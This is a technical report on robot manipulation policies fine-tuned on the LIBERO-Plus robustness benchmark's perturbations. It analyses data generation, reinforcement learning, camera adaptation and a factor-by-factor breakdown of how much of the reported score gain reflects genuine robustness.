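# Training Robot Policies on a Robustness Benchmark's Own Perturbations: What the Score Gains Show and How to Test Them

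## Robot policies and simulated perturbation tests

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, an instruction and the arm's reported state into robot motions. Researchers mostly compare policies in simulation, where they count how often each one succeeds at a fixed set of tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. A robustness benchmark repeats those tasks under perturbations, which are controlled changes to the scene, the sensors, the robot or the instruction that leave the task solvable, such as moving the camera a little to the left or changing the table's texture. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 such variants and found that policies with near-perfect scores on the original tasks failed on many of them, and that further training on perturbed examples raises the score sharply. The higher score could mean that the policy has become robust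 in general, or only that it has fitted the particular changes in its training data.

### Learning from demonstrations and scoring an episode

Most manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task by remote control, and the log of that run, called a demonstration, stores the camera images and the commanded motion at every time step. Training then adjusts the policy until its output resembles the logged motions, a method called behavioural cloning. In the notation of *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), training minimizes the sum of L(π(oₜ; T), aₜ) over the time steps t of a demonstration, averaged over all demonstrations. Here π is the policy, oₜ is everything the sensors have recorded up to step t, T is the task, aₜ is the demonstrator's motion, and L is a penalty that grows with the mismatch. The formula has no term for success, and it constrains the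 policy only in situations that the demonstrator passed through. When a camera image is unlike any in the logs, the arm's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates.

The policies here are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on images and text and learn to output robot actions. OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024, was trained further on more than 970,000 recorded robot runs, as Fei and colleagues describe. The last stage is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the target tasks. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), for example, used 1,693 demonstrations to cover 40 tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, the main baseline below, is a variant of OpenVLA that predicts a whole sequence of continuous actions in one pass.

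In each test episode, the simulator places the objects and the policy then controls the robot. In a typical loop, such as the one in *MiniWAM* (2026), the policy receives images, predicts the next 16 motions and executes ten of them before it receives new images. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can directly check a goal formula such as On(bowl, plate) or Open(drawer). The episode succeeds once every part of the formula holds, and fails if time runs out first. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed, regardless of how clumsily the robot moved.

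Evaluators choose some of the settings themselves, and these choices can affect success rates. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) allows 280 steps (14 seconds of simulated time) for a short task, while *MiniWAM* allows 400. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues also found that the success rate of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, rose from 85.7% to 98.2% on one group of tasks when the model executed ten motions between observations instead of fifty.

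### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO for a different purpose, to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from the old ones to the new. Of its 130 tasks, VLA developers mostly report on 40, in four suites of ten:

- Spatial: every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction says which of two identical bowls to take.
- Object: each task names a different grocery item to put in a basket.
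- Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the thing to be done changes.
- Long: each task chains several actions, such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it.

Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations and 50 saved starting arrangements for testing, so a full evaluation runs 2,000 episodes. LIBERO became the field's standard benchmark. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Strong policies now have success rates above 95%.

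The test starts lie very close to the training starts. Ide and colleagues report that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target object stands in the same spot in all 50 test arrangements, and that across the suite it is never more than 4.8 millimetres from a position in the demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network of about 90 million parameters that receives a learned code for each task instead of the written instruction. It scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long, within a point of the best published result on every suite except Long. They conclude that a high LIBERO score is not, on its own, evidence of general ability, though a capable policy will get one too. They also drew new starting arrangements from LIBERO's own generator, and the success rates of three policies changed by less than a point, so the policies had not merely memorized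 the 50 saved arrangements. The weakness is the narrow range of arrangements that the generator covers.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of memorized motions in *LIBERO-PRO*. They moved the target object, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated one, or swapped the instruction for nonsense, and in their example tasks the arm traced nearly the same path each time. Policies that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to zero or close to it when objects moved or when the instruction asked for a different object or action, even one that occurred elsewhere in training. π0.5 was a partial exception, scoring 38% on the Goal suite with moved objects, but only 8% on Long. Recoloured objects and paraphrased instructions hardly lowered the scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to memorization too, since a policy that replays a stored motion will not react to harmless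 changes either. The motion traces are stronger evidence than the scores, because a score of zero could also mean that the changed task had become too hard.

Ide and colleagues addressed that last possibility. They moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the placements at which a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time, so the tasks were still feasible. The success rate of X-VLA, another recent VLA, still fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while that of π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 89.5%. Two policies with nearly equal LIBERO scores thus differed by 67 points once the object moved a few centimetres. Memorization therefore seems to be a property of some policies more than of VLAs in general.

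### The LIBERO-Plus test

LIBERO-Plus applies seven perturbation types to the same 40 tasks. A perturbation type is a class of perturbations that one mechanism produces. Fei and colleagues divide the types into 21 components and describe 20 of them in their appendix.

| Perturbation type | What changes | Test variants | OpenVLA-OFT success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | The external camera moves back to as much as twice its distance, shifts around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turns in place by 2° to 10° | 1,599 | 56.4 |
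| Robot starting pose | The arm's joints start at different angles | 1,550 | 31.9 |
| Instruction wording | A language model adds irrelevant context, describes objects indirectly or alters the reasoning needed | 1,537 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 | 88.7 |
| Background | Textures of the room or the work surface | 1,076 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | Three kinds of blur, fog, or distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 | 75.8 |
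| Object layout | Extra objects from a pool of 416, or a shifted or turned target | 1,525 | 74.2 |

To build the test, Fei and colleagues generated 500 candidates for each combination of task suite and perturbation type, 14,000 in total, and ran several baseline policies on them. To keep scores from bunching near 100%, they removed the candidates that all or a large majority of those policies solved. They also balanced the numbers across components, which left 10,030 variants. Because of the filter, a LIBERO-Plus score on camera shifts measures how a policy performs on shifts that 2025 policies had some difficulty with, so it does not estimate how often the policy succeeds under a randomly chosen shift.

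The difficulty levels depend on those policies too. Fei and colleagues ran four of them (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) on every variant. Level 1 holds the variants that all four solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on to level 5, which none solved. A level therefore differs from severity, which is the physical size of a perturbation within its type. The levels carry over only loosely to other policies. *Leap-VLA* (2026), a later policy trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, succeeded on 80.4% of level 1 and 53.3% of level 5, so many of the variants that none of the four older policies solved are still solvable.

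Evaluators run each variant once, and *RoboSeed* (2026) points out that one episode cannot show whether a policy would succeed again on the same variant. Averages over many variants are less noisy. With 1,599 camera variants and a success rate near 56%, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points if the variants were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the variants all derive from 40 tasks.

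A flaw in LIBERO-Plus affects how to read every row of the table except the one for wording. Ide and colleagues found that the benchmark appends the perturbation's parameters to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 variants. A policy facing a moved camera may receive the ordinary instruction followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When they removed this text, two versions of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, gained up to 51.7 points on a suite, while the other eight policies changed by at most 8.2. The camera score therefore largely reflects the effect of the camera change for most policies, but for the two SmolVLA versions it was due in good part to the added text.

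### How fragile the 2025 policies were

In the analysis before the filtering, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 97.1% of the unperturbed tasks, 59.7% under camera changes and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Its success rates in the final test were slightly lower for both types of change, as expected from the filtering. Under lighting changes, its rate rose from 85.8% to 88.7%, perhaps because balancing the components altered the mix. Other policies did far worse. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% under camera changes and to 6.6% under changed starting poses.

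Part of the spread comes from whether a policy receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The camera perturbations move only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera keeps one undisturbed view. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, and its success rate under camera changes was 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the version with both cameras.

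A small drop in success can reflect a policy's limited use of the perturbed input rather than robustness. OpenVLA-OFT kept 81.5% under reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues gave it an empty instruction, its success on the Object suite barely changed, and when they asked for a different object in the same scene, the arm usually fetched the original one. Some other policies do follow instructions on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. When Ide and colleagues gave a range of these policies the instruction of a different task, each completed the requested task in at least 75.8% of episodes and never completed the original one.

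Later policies score higher overall on the test. *CogACT2* (2026) lists a score of 84.4% for π0.5, which was fine-tuned only on unperturbed LIBERO tasks, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### Five steps away from the training data

Nearly all the scores so far belong to policies that learned the tasks from ordinary, unperturbed demonstrations. Perturbation training means fine-tuning a policy on demonstrations that someone has recorded or replayed under perturbations, and Fei and colleagues supply a set of more than 20,000 for the purpose. Two of the ten policies in Ide and colleagues' instruction experiments, one version of SmolVLA and one of OpenVLA-OFT, had already trained on LIBERO-Plus data. Once a policy has trained on moved cameras, its success with moved cameras means something different, and how much it means depends on how far the test lies from the training data. Five steps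 of increasing distance are useful for keeping track:

1. New instance. The perturbation type occurs in training, and the test uses a setting that training skipped. A policy that trained with the camera 20 and 40 degrees to the left faces a camera at 30 degrees.
2. Higher severity. The type is again a trained one, but the change is larger than any in the training data. The same camera now stands at 60 degrees.
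3. New type. The perturbation works by a mechanism that training never included, such as fog in the image for a policy that trained only on moved cameras and altered lighting. This is a held-out type.
4. New task. The policy has to do something that none of its demonstrations show. The changed goals in LIBERO-PRO belong here.
5. Real robot. A physical arm works in a physical room, where viewpoint, light, friction and delays all differ from the simulator at once and nobody has set their values. Jiang and colleagues note that no agreed set of real-world tasks exists for such a test, which is one reason the field leans on simulation.

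The order is a rule of thumb. An extreme camera angle can be harder than a faint fog, and the boundary between an instance and a type depends on how finely one divides the types. For example, motion blur and Gaussian blur both smear the image, and LIBERO-Plus counts them as one type. Someone who counted them as two could train on one, test on the other, and report success on a "new type" that differs very little from the one used in training.

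When a policy is trained on a perturbation type and then tested on LIBERO-Plus, its score on that type measures the first step and perhaps some of the second. People usually want to claim that the policy has become robust, which concerns at least the third step, and anyone who means to use the robot cares about the fifth. The question is how much of the gain remains at each step. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target, is a reason to expect some loss across these steps, but it can't tell us where the loss begins or how large it is.

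## Making perturbed training data and fine-tuning on it

The score gains on LIBERO-Plus come from training on data that Fei and colleagues built from existing demonstrations, without anyone having to steer a robot again. This method cannot reliably produce data for changes that require a new motion, and the training set does not include such changes.

### The LIBERO-Plus recipe

Fei and colleagues reran the program that had generated the test, with new settings. It produced scenes with different added objects, textures, lights, camera angles (5 degrees away from those in the test) and amounts of blur and fog. A language model wrote more versions of the instructions. In each scene, the simulator then executed the logged motions of an original LIBERO demonstration while the cameras recorded the altered view, a method called demonstration replay. The team kept only runs that completed the task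 and removed idle steps, in which the log holds no real command. A policy that learns to imitate pauses can stop and never start again, because the next image looks just like the last one.

The replays came to 2,400 trajectories (complete recorded runs) with added objects and 4,000 for each of five other types of perturbation: camera, lighting, background, sensor noise and wording. Of these 22,400, more than 20,000 remained after filtering. LIBERO has 2,000 original demonstrations for these 40 tasks, so each would be replayed about eleven times if they were used equally. Replay adds variety only to the images and the wording, not to the arm's motions, though Fei and colleagues plot the distribution of those motions to show how diverse the data are.

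Fine-tuning started from the published OpenVLA-OFT weights and ran for 100,000 updates on eight A100 GPUs. Each update used 512 examples, for a total of 51.2 million. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴, with a warm-up followed by a gradual decline. The optimizer was AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. The resulting policy, which this report calls OFT-Plus, succeeded on 79.5% of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

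*LIBERO EDA Hosted Data*, a dataset for browsing LIBERO recordings that links to the public release, lists 14,347 LIBERO-Plus training trajectories, well short of 20,000. The gap may come from stricter filtering or a partial upload. Either way, a policy trained on the public files is probably not an exact copy of OFT-Plus, so anyone who wants to repeat this should count the files first.

### Which perturbations replay can handle

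Replay changes the inputs in the imitation formula but keeps the same target. If g is a perturbation, the penalty L(π(oₜ; T), aₜ) becomes L(π(g(oₜ); g(T)), aₜ), averaged over perturbations as well as demonstrations. The method therefore assumes that the demonstrator's motion aₜ is still correct after the perturbation.

Whether replaying logged actions in a perturbed scene is correct depends on what an action consists of. In RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning framework, each action has seven numbers: three for a change in the hand's position, three for a change in its rotation and one for the gripper. Suppose the logged motions add up to 20 centimetres forward and 10 down, after which the gripper closes on a bowl. If the wall's texture changes to brick or the camera moves, the bowl is still in the same place relative to the hand, and the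 replay picks it up. If the bowl is 5 centimetres further left, the gripper misses it. The gripper also misses if the hand starts 5 centimetres further left, because the whole path shifts. Replay doesn't use the images, so nothing corrects the error.

| Change | Does the recorded motion still work? | Trajectories before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Yes | 4,000 |
| Lighting | Yes | 4,000 |
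| Background | Yes | 4,000 |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 4,000 |
| Instruction wording | Yes, if the meaning is the same | 4,000 |
| Layout: added objects | Unless an object is in the way | 2,400 |
| Layout: moved or turned target | Usually not | 0 |
| Robot starting pose | Usually not | 0 |

Fei and colleagues left out moved targets because automatically generated trajectories were not reliable enough. They don't explain why they also left out changed starting poses, but the same obstacle applies. OFT-Plus still succeeded on only 30.3% of the test variants with changed starting poses. The choice of trained types seems to follow from what was easy to generate, so it is weak evidence of which changes matter most to a working robot.

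The success filter also skews the data on added objects. If a new milk carton stands in the arm's path, the replay may hit it and fail, and the filter then removes that replay from the training set. The remaining replays mostly have added objects that the old path happens to avoid. A policy can learn from them to ignore extra objects, but none of them shows the arm steering around one. One of the failures that Fei and colleagues illustrate is an arm hitting an added object because it did not rotate out of the way.

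Replay could also handle a new starting pose if a planner first moved the arm to the recorded one. The demonstrations would be valid, but they would teach the policy to detour through the old starting pose. If the log stored absolute positions instead of relative changes, the arm might return to the demonstrator's path without a planner. Neither method helps when the target has moved.

### Fresh demonstrations

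The direct solution is to record new demonstrations in the perturbed scenes. A person can steer the arm, or a scripted controller can read the exact object positions from the simulator and compute a path. Each motion then suits its own scene, even when the target has moved or the starting pose has changed. This is expensive, at least with human operators.

RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, provides some evidence of the benefit. Its randomized scenes vary textures, lighting, clutter, instruction wording and table height, and a different table height requires different motions. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for π0.5 with two training sets. Trained only on demonstrations from clean scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 46.0% of randomized episodes and 70.7% of clean ones. When the training set also included demonstrations from randomized scenes,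 it succeeded in 76.8% and 82.7%, respectively. The second training set is larger, which may account for part of the gain, particularly in the clean scenes.

New demonstrations can cause failures if they are inconsistent. If some operators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that outputs a single best guess, as OpenVLA-OFT does, may steer between the two paths and hit the obstacle. In the videos, this looks like hesitation or a collision where every demonstrator succeeded.

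### Reinforcement learning inside the perturbed benchmark

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations of the perturbed scenes. The policy attempts the tasks, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark* provides the software and commands for this on perturbed suites, starting from OpenVLA-OFT models already trained on LIBERO tasks. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise.

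One of the two available algorithms, GRPO, has the policy attempt the same task several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes get a weight of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The other algorithm, PPO, uses a learned estimate of the expected reward in place of the group average. Both can handle moved targets and changed starting poses because the policy finds its own motions. The policy also practises recovering from its own mistakes, and demonstrations seldom show such recoveries.

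The method needs occasional successes. When all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and GRPO learns nothing from the group. This would happen in about 58% of groups at π0's success rate of 6.6% under changed starting poses, and in about 5% at OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9%. Real variants differ in difficulty, so the policy would learn nothing from some of them for a very long time. The typical sign of this is a total score that rises while scores on the hardest variants stay at zero.

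Reinforcement learning does not seem to improve robustness by itself. RIPT-VLA, which adds a stage of reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus in tests by Fei and colleagues, slightly below the original's 69.6%. Any large gain from training inside LIBERO-Plus would therefore probably come from the perturbed scenes.

Fei and colleagues describe the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants as test-only. The commands in RLinf's documentation, however, use the same LIBERO-Plus suite and configuration file for training and evaluation, and they include no step that sets variants aside. Someone who follows them as written may train the policy on the same variants later used to test it. A score from such a run would not show even the first of the five steps, success on a new instance of a trained type. Testing the policy on newly generated variants with other settings would reveal the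 problem, because its success rate would be lower.

### Adapting to a new camera from one demonstration

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a much smaller intervention in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*. They suspected that moving the camera distorts the features, the lists of numbers that the policy's vision encoder produces from an image, but leaves the policy's skill at moving the arm intact. If so, correcting the features should be enough.

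Their simplest correction is F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β, where F holds the features, γ and β are learned lists of 2,048 numbers each, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The same γ and β apply to every image, and the rest of the policy stays frozen. A larger version adjusts the encoder itself by replacing each weight matrix W in its linear layers with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. For comparison, Li and colleagues applied this kind of low-rank update across the whole policy. In each case, they trained on a single demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint.

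| What training adjusts in π0.5 | Trained parameters | Success from new viewpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5 |
| Scale and shift of the features | about 4,000 | 87.1 |
| Vision encoder, low-rank | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| Whole policy, low-rank | 467 million | 90.3 |

The second row is striking because some 4,000 numbers can hardly store a new skill, so π0.5 must have kept most of its ability to do the tasks when the camera moved. The method also needs little training. The encoder version used 64,000 examples (2,000 updates of 32 examples each) on one graphics processor, compared with 51.2 million examples for OFT-Plus. The quality of the demonstration seems to matter little, since clumsy ones still gave 90.7%. Li and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a new camera position in the same way on a real arm and report consistent success across five tasks.

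The experiment measures adjustment to a known viewpoint, since the demonstration comes from the new camera position. The result is therefore useful to someone who has remounted a camera, but less useful to someone who expects the camera to get bumped out of position. It also provides little evidence about other perturbation types, because π0.5 without any adaptation already scored above 93% under changed lighting, textures and image noise. The encoder version added at most 1.1 points there.

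The study also tests a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, apparently OFT-Plus. It succeeded in 88.1% of episodes with small camera shifts, 65.5% with medium ones and 42.1% with large ones. These results can't be compared fairly with those of the adapted π0.5, which builds on a stronger policy and had a demonstration from the new viewpoint. But the decline shows that the policy was still sensitive to camera position after training on thousands of replays from other angles.

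Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, which is much weaker than the experiment. They assume that a small change in the features changes the distribution of actions by at most K times as much (they write L for K). If a correction brings the features from the new viewpoint within ε of a reference point on average, the actions then differ from those at the reference point by at most Kε. But the reference point is a single average of the features from the original viewpoint. Setting γ to −1 and β to that average meets the condition with ε = 0, yet it gives the policy the same features whatever the camera records. Because the theorem holds even for a policy that gets no information from the camera, it can't explain why a policy that uses the camera succeeds.

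Adaptation with few parameters can also make a policy worse. Li and colleagues tried prompt learning, which adds learned extra inputs, and report an average of 75.1% over camera, lighting, texture and noise changes. This is below the 83.6% that π0.5 averages without adaptation in their own results, though they call it a modest improvement. Comparing the adapted policy with the unadapted one on every perturbation type would reveal such a drop. The same comparison is needed at the original viewpoint, because a correction fitted to one camera may distort the images from another. With only 4,000 numbers per camera, one could store a separate set for each.

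### Perturbations that no test supplied

Training on deliberate variation is older than VLAs. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions, then used it to guide a real robot's grasps. They hoped that after enough variation the real world would look like one more variation. Perturbation training for LIBERO-Plus uses the same technique, but its target is a published list of seven perturbation types rather than a physical room whose properties nobody had listed.

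Liu, Sima and colleagues stay closer to the older approach, starting from a suspected weakness in policies and designing perturbations against it. In successful demonstrations, the target object usually fills the wrist camera's view as the hand approaches, so a policy can learn to grasp whatever is prominent there and largely ignore the instruction. Their training method, PerturBot, inserts plausible extra objects into the wrist images, away from the path of the grasp so that the recorded action stays correct. It also adds detailed instructions, as well as segments of random and failed runs that are relabeled to describe what the arm actually did.

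The real-world test used a two-armed robot and 50 stored layouts of objects and containers. Ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5 gave 42% success, and the full method gave 84%. Twice as many ordinary demonstrations gave 48%, and generic image noise and dropout gave 44%, so neither more data nor generic disturbances explain the gain. The inserted objects alone gave 52%. With 50 trials, the uncertainty is about 14 points either way, so the 10-point gain from inserted objects alone could be due to chance.

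RoboTwin allows a rough comparison between generic perturbations and the benchmark's own. For a policy trained only on clean scenes, PerturBot raised success in randomized scenes from 46.0% to 58.2%. Adding the benchmark's own randomized demonstrations raised it from the same 46.0% to 76.8%. The generic method therefore achieved 12.2 of the 30.8 points, or about 40% of the gain. This does not show transfer to wholly unfamiliar types of perturbation, because the objects PerturBot inserts resemble RoboTwin's clutter. Without the inserted objects, success in randomized scenes was 49.8%.

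A generic perturbation may miss the policy's important weaknesses. The policy then does well on the perturbations it was trained on but no better than before on anything else, and its designer may not notice without an outside test.

### Errors that the training run does not reveal

Training on a perturbation that makes the recorded action wrong trains the policy to make a mistake. Liu, Sima and colleagues tested this by placing their extra objects anywhere in the wrist image, including on the path of the grasp, where the recorded motion runs through them. Success was 40%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning and 12 points below the version with careful placement. These differences are within the noise of 50 trials, but they are in the expected direction.

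Reworded instructions carry the same risk. LIBERO-Plus, for example, rewords "push the plate to the front of the stove" as a request to propel it toward "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment", which could equally mean the knobs. If a training instruction is this vague, the recorded motion is only one of several reasonable responses, but the policy learns to treat it as the right one. A person can find such cases by reading a sample of the rewrites without seeing the originals.

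The images and actions can also be mismatched throughout a dataset. typoverflow reports that in *libero_plus_10*, a converted copy of part of the LIBERO-Plus training data, the stored camera images are mirrored left to right but the positions and actions are not. The simulator returns its images upside down, and the program that saved them rotated them by 180 degrees, which left them upright but mirrored. A policy can learn from mirrored images as long as the test images are mirrored too. If they are not, the policy may reach left for an object on the right, even though its training error looked normal. Playing a few logged motions next to their images is enough to spot the mismatch.

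Fine-tuning can also make the policy worse at the original LIBERO tasks, which can be checked by running them again. With 2,000 independent episodes and a success rate near 97%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a two-point loss would be detectable. Judging by its counts, the LIBERO-Plus training set contains no unperturbed demonstrations. However, the 4,000 demonstrations with reworded instructions presumably keep the original scene and camera, which should limit forgetting in OFT-Plus.

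A policy that has stopped using the perturbed input is harder to detect, because its score under perturbation goes up. Liu, Sima and colleagues describe this problem with the quantity I(d; e | s), where d is the correct decision, e is the evidence it should rest on and s is an easier cue. The quantity measures how much information e adds about d once s is known. When it is zero in the training data, training does not reward the use of e. Under camera perturbations, for example, a policy can lower its training error by relying more on the undisturbed wrist view. That view can often be enough to complete a task. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external image with black frames, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes.

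A real-robot experiment in *PerturBot* shows that a policy can avoid distractors more often yet pick the correct object less often. Without a wrist camera, the policy went for a distracting object in 12% of trials, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it picked the object it had been told to pick in only 48%, compared with 88% for ordinary fine-tuning. PerturBot went for the distractor in 20% of trials and picked the right object in 90%.

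Liu, Sima and colleagues combine these two tests into a score that can be computed without a robot. R is the average size of the policy's response to edits that should not affect the action, relative to the size of the correct action. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes when an edit should affect the action. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the score is 2S(1 − R)/(S + 1 − R). A policy that ignores its input has R = 0, which is ideal, but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, the rank correlation between this score and the absence of shortcut failures on the robot was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for plain task success. Demonstration replay supplies training examples only for R, because it changes the input and keeps the action the same, so examples in which the action has to change must come from another source.

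## Reading the score recovery factor by factor

OFT-Plus scores about ten points higher on LIBERO-Plus than OpenVLA-OFT, but Fei and colleagues report a gain of 11.6 points because they compare it with OpenVLA-OFT_m (OFT_m), a single policy fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT in their results is a set of four policies, each fine-tuned on one suite. Neither baseline was trained on perturbed data. OFT_m is the closer match because OFT-Plus was also trained on a mix of suites, but the choice of baseline changes the conclusion for one of the seven perturbation types.

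OFT_m succeeded on 67.9% of the test. For OFT-Plus, the results table lists 79.5% and the text gives 79.6%. The public leaderboard also lists 79.6%, in a row that *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reproduces under the name "OpenVLA-OFT+". Recomputing the total from the scores on the seven perturbation types gives 79.56%, so the two figures are probably the same result rounded differently.

### Half of the gain comes from the camera

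*DIVA* (2026) states that the total is the share of all 10,030 variants on which the policy succeeds. Each type therefore counts in proportion to its number of variants, so the total is not a simple average of the seven type scores. A type's contribution to the overall gain is its gain times its number of variants, divided by 10,030. For the camera, this is 37.2 × 1,599 / 10,030 = 5.93 points.

| Perturbation type | OFT_m (%) | OFT-Plus (%) | Gain (points) | Contribution to total (points) | Score recovery (%) |
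|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 | 5.93 | 89 |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 1.71 | 56 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 | 1.35 | 31 |
| Robot starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 | 1.33 | 11 |
| Instruction wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 | 0.74 | 29 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 | 0.31 | 44 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 45 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 | 11.62 | 39 |

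The contributions add up to 11.62 points, which matches the published gain, and the camera accounts for 51% of it. Wording, background and lighting together add only 1.3 points.

The last column is the score recovery, the fraction of the success rate lost to perturbations that perturbation training restores. If a policy succeeds at rate u on the unperturbed tasks, b on the perturbed tasks before the training and a after it, the recovery is (a − b)/(u − b). The column uses u = 97.6%, OFT_m's success rate on the original tasks. Using this value assumes that a good policy could do as well on the perturbed tasks as on the originals, which may be false for some types of perturbation.

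The factors rank quite differently by points gained than by recovery. Lighting gained the fewest points but recovered 45% of its loss, because OFT_m had lost only 4.9 points to begin with. The starting pose gained almost four times as many points but recovered only 11% of its loss. Points are the right unit for explaining the headline result, while recovery is more useful for judging how much of a weakness the training removed. Recovery is much noisier when the loss is small. The lighting gain has a standard error of about one point, which is a fifth of the whole loss.

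OFT-Plus succeeded on 94.8% to 100% of the reworded tasks in Spatial, Object and Long, but on 55.1% in Goal, where the policy depends most on the instruction. OFT_m succeeded on 47.6% in Goal and OpenVLA-OFT on 53.2%. The training therefore left most of the wording problem unsolved in the suite that tests it best, and the improvement over OpenVLA-OFT there is within sampling error.

### Other weights give other headlines

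LIBERO-Plus has 1,599 camera variants because that many candidates remained after filtering and balancing. The number does not reflect how often cameras move in practice, so someone who knows the conditions a robot will face may want to weight the perturbation types differently. The table below recomputes the overall gain under a few weightings. Where a row fixes the weight of one type, the other types share the remaining weight in proportion to their numbers of variants.

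| Weighting | Gain over OFT_m (points) | Gain over OpenVLA-OFT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| By number of variants, as published | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| All seven types equal | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Half the weight on the camera | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| No weight on the camera | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Half the weight on the starting pose | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Starting pose only | 8.6 | −1.6 |

Weighting the factors equally changes little because they have fairly similar numbers of variants. The weight on the camera factor matters most. For a robot whose camera is bolted down, the gain over OpenVLA-OFT is half the published gain.

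Two policies can also reach nearly the same total with very different success rates on individual factors. *RoboSeed* lists ABot-M0, a policy trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, at 80.0% overall, half a point above OFT-Plus. ABot-M0 succeeded on 65.7% of the camera variants, 27 points below OFT-Plus, but on 60.8% of the changed starting poses, twice OFT-Plus's rate. Without the camera variants, ABot-M0's total would be 82.8% and OFT-Plus's would be 77.0%.

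The sources agree on the number of variants of each type but not on the number in each suite. Fei and colleagues list 2,293 Spatial variants, for example, while *DIVA* and *RoboSeed* both have 2,402. This doesn't affect the decomposition by type, but comparisons within a suite are a little less reliable because the public version of the benchmark may assign some variants to different suites than the published results did.

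No weighting of the scores can predict how a policy handles several changes at once, because nearly every variant in the test changes one type at a time. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes. The policy succeeded in 57.3% of episodes with a shifted camera, 39.1% with a changed starting pose and 19.1% with both. They give no such results for OFT-Plus, so its 92.8% on camera changes applies only to scenes where nothing else has changed.

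### The starting pose as a held-out type

Changed starting poses are the only perturbation type in the table that is entirely absent from the OFT-Plus training data. OFT-Plus succeeded on 30.3% of these variants, 8.6 points more than OFT_m and 1.6 points fewer than OpenVLA-OFT. Training on altered images therefore appears to help with unfamiliar arm positions too when the baseline is OFT_m, but not when it is OpenVLA-OFT.

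Sampling error could easily explain the loss of 1.6 points, or about 25 episodes, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. A gain of 8.6 points would be hard to attribute to chance in the test episodes.

Differences between training runs are a more serious problem. OFT_m and OpenVLA-OFT succeed about equally often on the original tasks (97.6% and 97.1%), and neither trained on perturbations, yet their scores with changed starting poses differ by 10.2 points. The gap can be much larger within a single suite. Under camera changes in Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT scored 88.3% and OFT_m 55.3%, while in Object OpenVLA-OFT scored 38.9% and OFT_m 70.2%. So an ordinary change in fine-tuning, without any perturbed data, can shift the starting-pose score by more than perturbation training did.

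This also makes the transfer ratio unstable. The ratio divides the average gain on held-out types by the average gain on trained types, so a value near 1 would mean that training helps about as much on changes it never included as on those it did. If layout counts as trained, the average gain on the six trained types is about 11.1 points with either baseline, but the ratio is 0.77 against OFT_m and −0.14 against OpenVLA-OFT. Someone could publish either ratio from the same OFT-Plus results. Even with the higher ratio, OFT-Plus still failed on about 70% of the held-out variants.

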